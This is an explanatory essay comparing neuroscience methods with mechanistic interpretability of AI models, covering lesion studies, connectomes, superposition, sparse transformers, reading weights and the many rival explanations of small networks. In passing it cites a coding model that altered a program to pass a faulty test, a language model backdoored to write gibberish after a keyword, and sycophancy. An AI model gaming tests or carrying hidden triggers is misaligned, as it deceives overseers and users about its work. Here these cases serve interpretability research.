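Neuroscientists have a stricter test called a double dissociation. If one lesion impairs behaviour X and spares Y, and a second lesion does the reverse, researchers conclude that the two parts serve separate functions. The adding machine can pass this test too, even though both faults are in the same carrying mechanism. If the second fault stops the machine from ever carrying a 1, it would get 4 + 5 right and 7 + 5 wrong, which would break the first game and spare the second.

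Lesion experiments can also fail to reveal parts that matter. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one unit and all 11 of its connections made almost no difference to the score, but removing only that unit's connection to itself hurt performance more than removing any other single connection. The unit would therefore have seemed unimportant if only whole units had been tested, but essential if only connections had been.

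Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed parts in many different combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, which is the average difference the part makes across those combinations. Suppose a network scores 10 points with either of two units and no more with both. Removing one unit at a time doesn't change the score, so neither seems to matter. But each unit's Shapley value is 5, because it adds 10 points when the other is missing and nothing when the other is present. In the network they studied, the unit that had seemed unimportant was the most influential by this measure. Ranking parts this way is more reliable than ranking them by single lesions, but it doesn't show what the parts do.

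### What follows from the failure

The argument of the microprocessor study runs as follows:

1. The researchers had the chip's complete wiring, a complete record of its activity during three games, and the ability to change any transistor.
2. They knew what a correct explanation would contain, including the registers, the adder and the instruction cycle.
3. Standard methods from neuroscience, applied to these data, did not produce that explanation.
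4. So complete data and these methods together are not always enough to explain how a system computes.
5. The methods are no more likely to succeed on a brain than on the chip.
6. So more data about brains may not lead to understanding unless the methods improve.

Step 4 is hard to dispute, because one counterexample shows that something isn't always enough. Extending the conclusion to brains depends on premise 5, which Jonas and Kording support by pointing out that the chip should be the easier case. The chip is small, has one type of transistor, and always responds to the same input in exactly the same way, whereas neurons are partly random and come in many types.

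The complete data was still useful. The researchers say they could not have written their paper without the chip's wiring diagram, because the simulation depended on it. An engineer could also learn far more from the diagram than their algorithms did. Much of what was missing was a theory of what to look for. The researchers acknowledge that they could have searched for an adder if they had used the knowledge that processors contain them.

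Jonas took a similar view of brains. When he and Kording answered readers' questions in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), he called connectomics "incredibly important" and suggested that it might help most in sensory and motor systems, where anatomy could show which of several existing theories is right. Kording added that nobody knew how much neural activity a full connectome could predict. Fly studies have since begun to answer that question, and the model of motion vision fits Jonas's expectation fairly well.

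Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests how researchers could develop a theory of the chip without starting from one. They would first control the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it behaves, then do the same with a handful to identify logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Finally, they would use the wiring diagram to see how these modules fit together. This could plausibly work on a chip, but Benster doubts that anyone can yet do it with a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules.

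### Was the test fair?

According to Jonas, one critic said the paper only showed that Jonas was a bad experimentalist, and many others accepted its criticism of every method except their own. The first criticism is partly fair. Good neuroscientists combine methods and design tasks to distinguish between explanations, whereas this study ran each analysis on three complicated programs that nobody had chosen for that purpose. The paper describes itself as a check on the naive use of these methods, and its evidence supports no broader criticism.

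A better choice of task would have helped the lesion study most. Suppose the adding machine only added pairs of digits. With the carry stuck on, it would get every sum below 10 wrong by ten and every other sum right. That pattern would strongly suggest what the broken part does. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. But to set up such a test, an experimenter has to control what the system is computing and already suspect that addition is one of its operations. In an animal, even a simple task involves several processes at once, such as attention and movement.

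SelfAwarePatterns raises a more basic objection, that the lesions tested the chip at the wrong level. A processor is a general-purpose machine, so a fair test would measure which lesions impair its general abilities, such as arithmetic. Brains may also be better suited to lesion studies, since damage to a particular region very often causes a particular loss. Neurons are roughly a million times slower than modern processors, so a brain may need dedicated hardware for functions that a processor could run as software.

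The feeding experiments in flies give this view some support, since activating particular cell types produced a particular movement. But some lesions are hard to interpret even when the hardware is dedicated. Benster describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed cells in an area that seemed important for swimming in young zebrafish, and the fish began to swim more often.

Brains evolved, which is another reason for caution. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, points out that a radio, unlike a living cell, comes with an instruction manual. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years and gave it modules that engineers could name and test. An evolved brain may have no such modules, in which case the kind of explanation that was missing for the chip may not exist for the brain. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from a processor to a brain.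 This weakens premise 5, but it gives little reason to expect the same methods to succeed on brains, so anyone who relies on them there still needs separate evidence that they work.

Jonas and Kording suggested that neuroscientists should routinely test their methods on artificial systems for which the correct answer is independently known. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now do something similar with small networks whose workings they know.

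### The games were not in the chip

Even a perfect account of the processor would have left out the games it ran. All three ran on identical wiring. Each game was a list of instructions, stored in a separate memory, that the processor read as the game ran. Someone who had only the wiring diagram could in principle work out the registers, the adder and the instruction cycle, but could not tell that the chip had ever run *Donkey Kong*.

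The recordings of activity, however, did contain part of each game's program, because instructions pass through the chip as voltages. Only someone who knew the chip's instruction set could read them, and the recordings covered only the few seconds that the researchers simulated.

Suppose someone watches *Space Invaders* and says that the machine is trying to get the aliens to the bottom of the screen. Whether or not it makes sense to attribute goals to a video game, this claim can't be about the processor alone, because loading *Pitfall* would make it false without changing any of the processor's transistors.

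The separation also lets people control a system without understanding its hardware. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, Kamoun (2017) replied to Lazebnik that biologists can edit a genome much as software engineers edit code, without deeply understanding the organism. Similarly, a programmer can write a new game for the 6502 without knowing where the adder is on the chip.

It is less clear how much of an animal's behaviour depends on something like software. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Jonas thinks we can't rule out a large layer of software in the brain. But a new program can't be loaded into a fly, and learning changes its synapses, so at least part of what it has learned is in its connections. A language model resembles both a fly and a microprocessor, because what it learned in training is in its weights but many of its instructions come from outside.

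## What does access to a model's weights and activations add to a wiring diagram?

Jonas and Kording could see far more of their chip than anyone can see of a fly. Researchers who download an AI model are in a similar position. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, listed ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. His examples were mostly networks that recognise objects in photographs. Most of his list also holds for today's language models, though some of it needs qualifying. Studying the fly also has advantages, which he did not set out to cover.

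### Exact weights and known units

A model file contains the exact strength and sign of every connection, which researchers have to estimate for a fly. Researchers also know the rule each unit follows, because the model's developers wrote it, whereas Shiu and colleagues had to assume a rule for the fly's neurons.

With exact weights, a missing connection is strong evidence that a network does not use a given input. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined a small network that plays *Breakout*, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training it. Two language models then translated the weights into ordinary code, and their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.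 The network works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. It has no connection to the inputs that show where the bricks are.

The network can't be adjusting its play to the bricks, so "keeping the ball in play" describes any goal it has better than "breaking bricks", which is probably what someone watching the game would say. A connectome could rarely support such a firm conclusion, because it may have missed a weak connection. Most trained models can't support one either, because training usually leaves nearly all of their weights nonzero, whereas Astra made only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights nonzero.

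Language models also have a component called attention, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The model uses its weights to calculate how much to take from each position, but the result also depends on the text, so part of the effective wiring exists only during a run.

### Recording and replaying

A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal a limited number of stimuli. Olah points out that he can record every unit in a network on millions of inputs, with no measurement noise or synaptic fatigue. He can also record from the same, unchanged units again later.

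More recording doesn't always bring more understanding. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that neuroscientists have greatly improved their recordings over the past decade but still lack a theory that links the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour. For questions about goals, the ability to replay an episode exactly may be more useful than more data. For example, if researchers had saved the context of the coding model that changed a program to satisfy a faulty test, they could rerun the episode with only that test replaced by a sound one and compare the two runs. If they also used the same random choices between possible next words, any difference would come from the test.

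A fly can't repeat a trial in this way. By the second attempt it is a little hungrier or has learned something from the first, so experimenters average over many trials and many flies. Replay has a practical limit for AI models too. If a model searched the web, researchers need a saved copy of the results, because a new search might return different ones.

### Interventions and gradients

Researchers can change any unit or weight in a model at any step, whereas switching on a fly's neurons with light usually affects a whole group of cells.

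Olah describes an experiment in which Hilton and colleagues removed certain features from a game-playing network. The network became blind to one kind of enemy but kept its other abilities. If it then walked into that enemy, that would not show it had stopped trying to survive, since it could no longer detect the danger. Interventions like this help separate what a system detects from what it is trying to do. Olah also cites a project in which Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of a vision network from scratch and spliced their version into the original, which no one can do with a fly's brain.

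Researchers can also use gradients, which developers calculate to train models. A gradient shows how much a small change in each number would change an output. In the three-unit network from earlier, an extra unit of sweetness raises C by 2 and an extra unit of bitterness lowers it by 3, as long as C is above zero. By following this gradient, researchers would soon find the input C responds to most, which is very sweet food with no bitterness.

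In a vision network, a program can start with random noise and follow the gradient to produce an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Olah uses such images to test whether a unit detects a dog's head or only its ear. Ordinary photographs may not settle this, because heads and ears usually appear together. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the unit's activation, so an image that contains only an ear suggests an ear detector. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to imitate a neuron and optimising images for the imitation. However, Olah warns that the image might contain something that excites the imitation but not the neuron.

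Inputs are harder to optimise for language models than for vision networks, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make one word slightly more like another and still have readable text. Gradients for activations and weights work equally well in both.

### One model in many laboratories

Researchers can all examine the same unit in an artificial neural network and build on one another's results. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, a standard vision network, detects cars, and each of them can study it. Two neuroscientists rarely study the same living neuron, and whoever found it soon loses access to it. A published connectome lets anyone look up the same neuron, but the mapped fly is dead, so to record activity they have to find that neuron's counterpart in another animal.

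Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training, are another advantage, though Olah did not list them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small language model released with all its checkpoints. If the developers of the coding model had kept its checkpoints, researchers could find out whether it began to satisfy faulty tests before or after a stage of training that rewarded passing them. Biologists have maps of a larva and of adult flies, but these were different animals, and biologists can't return an adult to its earlier state.

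### What is easier about the insect

One of Olah's advantages, weight-tying, helps less with language models. The vision networks he studied reuse the same weights at every place in an image, so an edge detector in one corner has identical copies everywhere else. He counts only about 1,000 distinct units in InceptionV1's early vision, very broadly defined, compared with about 150 million neurons in the corresponding area of the human brain. A small team could study all 1,000. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in the text, but large ones still have far too many distinct units for anyone to examine one by one.

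Insect researchers have something closer to what Olah had, because the same cell types recur across the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues relied on this in treating neurons of the same type as alike. A fly's neuron is much more complicated than an artificial unit, but biologists can at least aim for a complete list of types.

Biologists also know that a fly has to find food and mates and avoid predators, so they have a short list of plausible goals before they look at any wiring. They can change these needs too. If a larva stops crawling towards an odour after a large meal, that supports the idea that it was looking for food. A language model has no comparable needs for researchers to change. Users ask it to do almost anything, so the list of goals it might have in a particular conversation is much longer.

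Biologists can also compare circuits between animals. They now have maps of a male and a female fly and can look for the same cell types in related species. A circuit that turns up repeatedly is less likely to be an accident of one animal. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes something similar in vision models, where separate models learn the same features with the same connections between them. He calls this universality.

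### Why exact weights are hard to read

A single unit in an artificial network often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Suppose a network has two units, P and Q, and needs to keep track of three kinds of text. French sets P to 1, computer code sets Q to 1, and a recipe sets both to 1. Three later units then detect each kind as follows, with any negative result becoming zero:

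| Text | P | Q | French detector: P − Q | Code detector: Q − P | Recipe detector: P + Q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two units are enough for three features if the features rarely occur together. A program with French comments would set both units to 1, and the network would misclassify it as a recipe.

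A researcher who recorded only P would find that it responds to French and to recipes, and might look for something they have in common. Removing P would also be misleading, because the network would no longer detect French and would treat a recipe as code, with P at 0 and Q at 1. Similarly, a unit in the coding model that registers a faulty test might also do an unrelated job. If silencing the unit changed the model's edits, the loss of that other job might be the reason.

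Superposition also affects connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between more interpretable parts, such as word fragments and features. The strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment makes the model more likely to predict "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because the model passes information about 4,096 fragments through 256 shared channels, which creates some unwanted connections alongside the useful ones.

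Other connections usually override this one, so it does little damage. But someone who took the largest weights to be the model's most important rules would be wrong about this connection. To find out which connections mattered, the researchers had to estimate their effects over about 537 million fragments of text. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect barely changed the model's predictions.

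To deal with superposition, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The original neurons may still be useful, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions using single neurons could be as sparse as those using autoencoder features.

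### Training a model to be readable

Developers could instead train a model to discourage superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, so the model had less room to spread a concept over many units.

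To find the circuit for a task, a program removed as many of the model's parts as it could while the model still performed the task well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention component then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. On average, the circuits for 20 such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

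The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One sparse model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did start closing nested lists wrongly when given one. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

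For models of a given size, setting more weights to zero made them easier to understand but worsened their predictions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones, but they hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year after their paper, still described it as challenging to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

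Even in sparse models, most individual weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when its removal mattered. They then tested each rule on new text. By their strictest measure, they found reliable rules for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. These rules describe when a weight matters but don't fully explain what it does.

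The small circuits may also misrepresent the models they come from. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then looked for circuits that complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Kim urged" with "him" or "her", using only examples in which the two people were of different sexes. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people were of the same sex, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. These circuits apparently gave the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. Drori attributes the failure to the method used to remove parts of the model, rather than to sparse training itself.

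All of these tasks are much simpler than pursuing a goal. When Gao announced the study on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits. He presumed that circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match an ordinary one on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking, but they tried this only on very simple tasks, such as choosing a quotation mark.

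### Reading weights without running the model

A network's weights and architecture fully specify what it will do with any input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. In principle, then, they contain everything that running the model would reveal. They might even reveal more than a set of tests could, since tests cover only the inputs someone thinks to try. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may behave normally until a particular word appears in its input.

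In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read weights directly. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises their experiments. Astra received the weights of four small game-playing networks as text and named the game each one played, without using tools or choosing from a list of options. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled, by changing 3.5 per cent of the network's weights.

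Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether this kind of reading depends on familiarity by giving another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters each. Claude could not run the networks or use any tools. When a network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs, Claude identified the collection and correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals.

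Ahmed then rearranged the order of the outputs. Claude found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions but named them as if the order were still standard, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It also examined a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, concluded that the network had learned from animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Claude could infer from the weights which outputs belonged together, but it took the names largely from its memory of famous image collections. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

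Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found similar limits when they repeated and extended the MIT experiments with Astra. They trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that appear in nine holes. Astra located the holes and named the game in all three attempts. However, it misunderstood how the game worked. It thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the action that normally means "do nothing".

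They also gave Astra two small language models, one trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra identified the altered model in 10 out of 10 attempts when the harmful examples appeared throughout training. When they appeared only at the end, it succeeded in 7 out of 10, which could easily be luck. Astra never found the keyword or described what the model would do, so its results might be enough to decide which model to investigate, but not to say what is wrong with it.

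Running a model can reveal traits that inspecting its weights does not. According to Ahmed, the MIT researchers found that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users. Astra could tell them apart once it could inspect their attention patterns, which depend on the text the models are processing.

### Who has this access

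Outside researchers often can't examine the most capable models in any of these ways. Goworek and colleagues could download several models, including Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, but could use Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only as services. They wanted to know whether the companies had built their latest models on older ones. Since they couldn't see how the companies train them, they sent the same twelve short texts to each model and compared how many fragments it divided them into. A model built from scratch often divides text differently. The counts matched across several generations, which suggested, but did not prove, that the companies had further trained existing models.

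A fly laboratory can record from its animals and switch their neurons on, so in practice it may have better access to a fly than an outside researcher has to Astra. The companies can also change or withdraw a model, so researchers lose the advantage of sharing one unchanging "brain". In the table below, the AI models column assumes that researchers have the weights and can run them, except in the last row.

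| Item | Connectome | AI model | Bearing on goal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Synapse counts, with signs predicted from images | Exact weights and signs | A missing path can rule out the use of some information. A large weight doesn't prove that the model uses it. |
| Activity | None in the map; partial recordings from other flies | Every activation on any chosen input | Activations may show whether a system registered a fact that it then ignored. |
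| Replay | No trial repeats exactly | Exact, if someone saved the context | Researchers can change one fact and see whether behaviour follows it. |
| Interventions | Chosen cells in other, living flies | Any unit or weight, at any step | They test whether information affects behaviour, though a unit may have several jobs. |
| Optimised inputs | Through an artificial imitation of a neuron | Direct, but awkward for text | They can separate targets that normally occur together. |
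| Development | Different animals at different ages | Checkpoints, if the developer kept them | They can show when a behaviour appeared. |
| Parts | Recurring cell types | Many distinct units, often with mixed roles | It is easier to follow a candidate goal through a circuit with known parts. |
| Candidate goals | A short list, from the animal's needs and way of life | A long and open list | Researchers need candidates before they can design a test. |
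| Comparison | Other individuals, sexes and species | Other models with available weights | A recurring circuit is less likely to be an accident. |
| Who can look | Anyone, once the map is public | Often only the developer, for the most capable models | Outsiders may have to rely on behaviour and on what the developer reports. |

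## Can one network support several different mechanistic explanations?

Jonas and Kording used methods that neuroscientists had developed for brains, so their failure to explain a chip may tell us little about AI research. Mechanistic interpretability has its own methods, and its subject is easier to study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about a network's learning process is hidden, and that the main obstacle to a theory of it is complexity. But when researchers searched very small networks exhaustively, they found many explanations of the same network that passed the usual tests. Explanations of networks that have learned nothing also pass some of those tests.

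### From finding information to explaining a computation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists and interpretability researchers draw conclusions from what they find inside a network. Researchers can find information in a network without knowing whether the network uses it. They can also show that a component affects behaviour without learning what it does, or learn what each component does without learning how the components work together.

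A probe that detects a faulty test from the coding model's activations shows only that the information can be decoded. In people, researchers can decode the category of a picture from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

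Intervening on a component can go further and show that it has a causal role. Neuroscientists have changed how people and monkeys perceive faces by stimulating face-selective areas of the brain, and AI researchers have changed the output of image networks by manipulating units that respond to recognisable objects. But several accounts of what a component does may predict the same effect.

Experiments on zebra finches show that the effect of an intervention can be misleading. Researchers disrupted the birds' singing at once when they suddenly silenced a brain region involved in song, but birds whose region was permanently destroyed had trouble for a while and then recovered. Someone who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the region was essential for singing. According to Hu and colleagues, the sudden silencing also disrupted the circuits that the region feeds into, so it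 did not isolate what the region itself does.

Removing parts of a language model can cause the opposite error, making a part seem less important than it is. If researchers remove some of a model's attention heads, the separate units of its attention component, later parts of the model may partly compensate, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head normally adds 5 points to the score of the correct next word, and later parts add 3 extra points when the head is missing. The score then falls by only 2 points instead of 5. The amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

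Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's causal role by stating the operation it supposedly performs and working out what else should be true if it does. For example, a researcher might think one part of the coding model compares each test with the user's instructions. Changing the instructions so that they conflict with a test should then change that part's output, but rewording them without changing their meaning should not. Either result would be more informative than finding that the model's edits get worse when the part is missing.

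The last step is to find out how the components depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might keep a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. The two sides therefore seem to be partly redundant, and an intact side can restore the other.

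In language models, this organisation may be more stable than the parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A list of one model's components might therefore be out of date after more training, while a description of how the roles fit together remained correct.

These rules are sensible, and many published claims about what a model represents would violate at least one of them. But Hu and colleagues do not show that following all of them leaves only one explanation.

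### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network can meet the standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could examine every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections.

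Méloux and colleagues used the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability. In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the same outputs as the whole when everything else is removed. They then interpret each unit in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. An interpretation is valid if the gates' outputs always match the activations. The team found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

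In the second strategy, researchers begin with a candidate algorithm and look for units that correspond to its steps. They test the match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the algorithm on two inputs and copy the value of one step from the first run into the second. They then do the same with the corresponding activations in the network and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR this way. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways.

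The tests did rule out some explanations. In a second network of the same size, the team tested all 56 XOR formulas a network of that depth could carry out, and only four passed. But that network also had 59 working circuits, with a total of 114,230 interpretations.

One of these circuits had 24 valid interpretations, and two of them show how such disagreements arise. Call the two units that feed its output S and T:

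| Inputs | S | T | Output | "Not S" | "T and not S" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One interpretation is that the output unit reverses S and ignores T, and the other is that it combines S and T. They imply different outputs only when S and T are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. A researcher could create that case by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing T's value with its value from the run on (1, 1). If the output stayed at 1, the first interpretation would be right about this case, and if it fell to 0, the second would be.

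This dispute would be easy to settle, so the largest counts probably exaggerate the problem. Those counts come from a test that compares gates with activations without patching anything. The 159 matches are more worrying because they had already passed every possible interchange intervention.

### Two explanations of a burglar alarm

A simpler network shows how two algorithms can both pass interchange intervention tests. Suppose a burglar alarm has three input units. The first is 1 when the alarm is armed, the second when the door is open, and the third when a sensor detects movement. The output unit adds the three values and subtracts 2, replacing any negative result with zero, so the alarm sounds only if all three inputs are 1.

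One researcher thinks the network first combines "armed" with "door open" to detect a breach, then checks for movement. Another thinks it first combines "door open" with "movement" to detect an intruder, then checks whether the alarm is armed. Both descriptions give the right output for all eight possible inputs.

They can test their explanations by patching between two runs. In run 1, the alarm is armed and the door is open, but nothing moves. In run 2, the alarm is off, the door is open and something moves. The output is 0 in both runs. The first researcher copies the "armed" and "door open" units from run 1 into run 2. Her explanation predicts that the breach will coincide with movement and set off the alarm. The alarm sounds, because 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. The second researcher copies the "door open" and "movement" units from run 2 into run 1. His explanation predicts that the armed alarm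 will detect an intruder, and the alarm sounds again.

Each explanation makes the correct prediction for all 64 ways of choosing a run to copy from and a run to copy into. Yet the network adds the three values at once, with no separate step for detecting either a breach or an intruder.

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked equally well in its last few layers alone.

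When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which uses its units for a huge number of tasks, has fewer rival explanations than these networks do. But nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check. The team reasonably says that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

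### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In these experiments, each step of an algorithm had to match units in a simple way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that limit. They studied causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, an algorithm counts as a description of a network if a map between the two makes interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. The map may use single units or combinations of them, and the theory does not limit how complicated the combinations can be.

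They proved that, with no such limit, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer can take on activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
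- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies heavily on the second assumption, that every input leaves different activations. Those activations can then serve as a label for the input. A complicated enough map can look up the label, calculate the algorithm's next step, and produce activations that make the network give the matching output. The map then does the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof's map as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits known cases without capturing a general rule.

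They also trained such maps in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango" and "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. The models came from Pythia, a family released with checkpoints from throughout training. Only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task.

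With a complicated map, the algorithm passed the interchange test perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complicated map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, although the model began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps. A perfect score was therefore not evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

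The maps sometimes failed. In a separate task, which involved judging whether pairs of objects match, one of three algorithms scored around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers think their map was too small, since the proof shows that a suitable one exists. Finding a map that fits the wrong algorithm may therefore still take some effort in practice.

Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to deal with superposition, raise a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained new autoencoders on the randomized models. They had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then tested how well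 the description identified the words that activated the feature in other examples.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from trained and random versions scored about equally well. The descriptions could still be accurate in both cases, because the standard score measures whether a description fits a feature, not whether the model learned that feature. In the random models, a feature tended to respond to one word or fragment, and a random network can pass on a word's identity without learning anything. In the trained models, features from later layers were less tied to single words.

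In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71 per cent of their variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

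They also trained autoencoders on a real language model with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual measures, including interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 compared with 0.72). An autoencoder's features can therefore be clearly described and help to steer the model even if they are not the features the model actually uses.

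### Narrowing the choice

One way to avoid the problem with complicated maps is to allow only simple ones. Most researchers already use linear maps, in which each step of an algorithm corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. In the name task, linear maps became more successful during training much as the model itself did, as one would hope. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is sometimes false. They found no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

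A limit on the map also wouldn't decide between the two explanations of the burglar alarm, since both use plain groups of units. Requiring each step to have its own unit would correctly reject both, but in a real network this rule would often reject correct explanations, because superposition spreads information over many units. Preferring the simplest explanation may not help much either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra part is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

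Testing explanations on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on names absent from its training data, it failed, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a step that the model applies to any name. Gao and colleagues passed a harder version of this test when they used a circuit to predict that their model would make mistakes on very long lists. However, new inputs can only distinguish between explanations that predict different outputs for some input, and the two accounts of the alarm predict the same output for all eight inputs.

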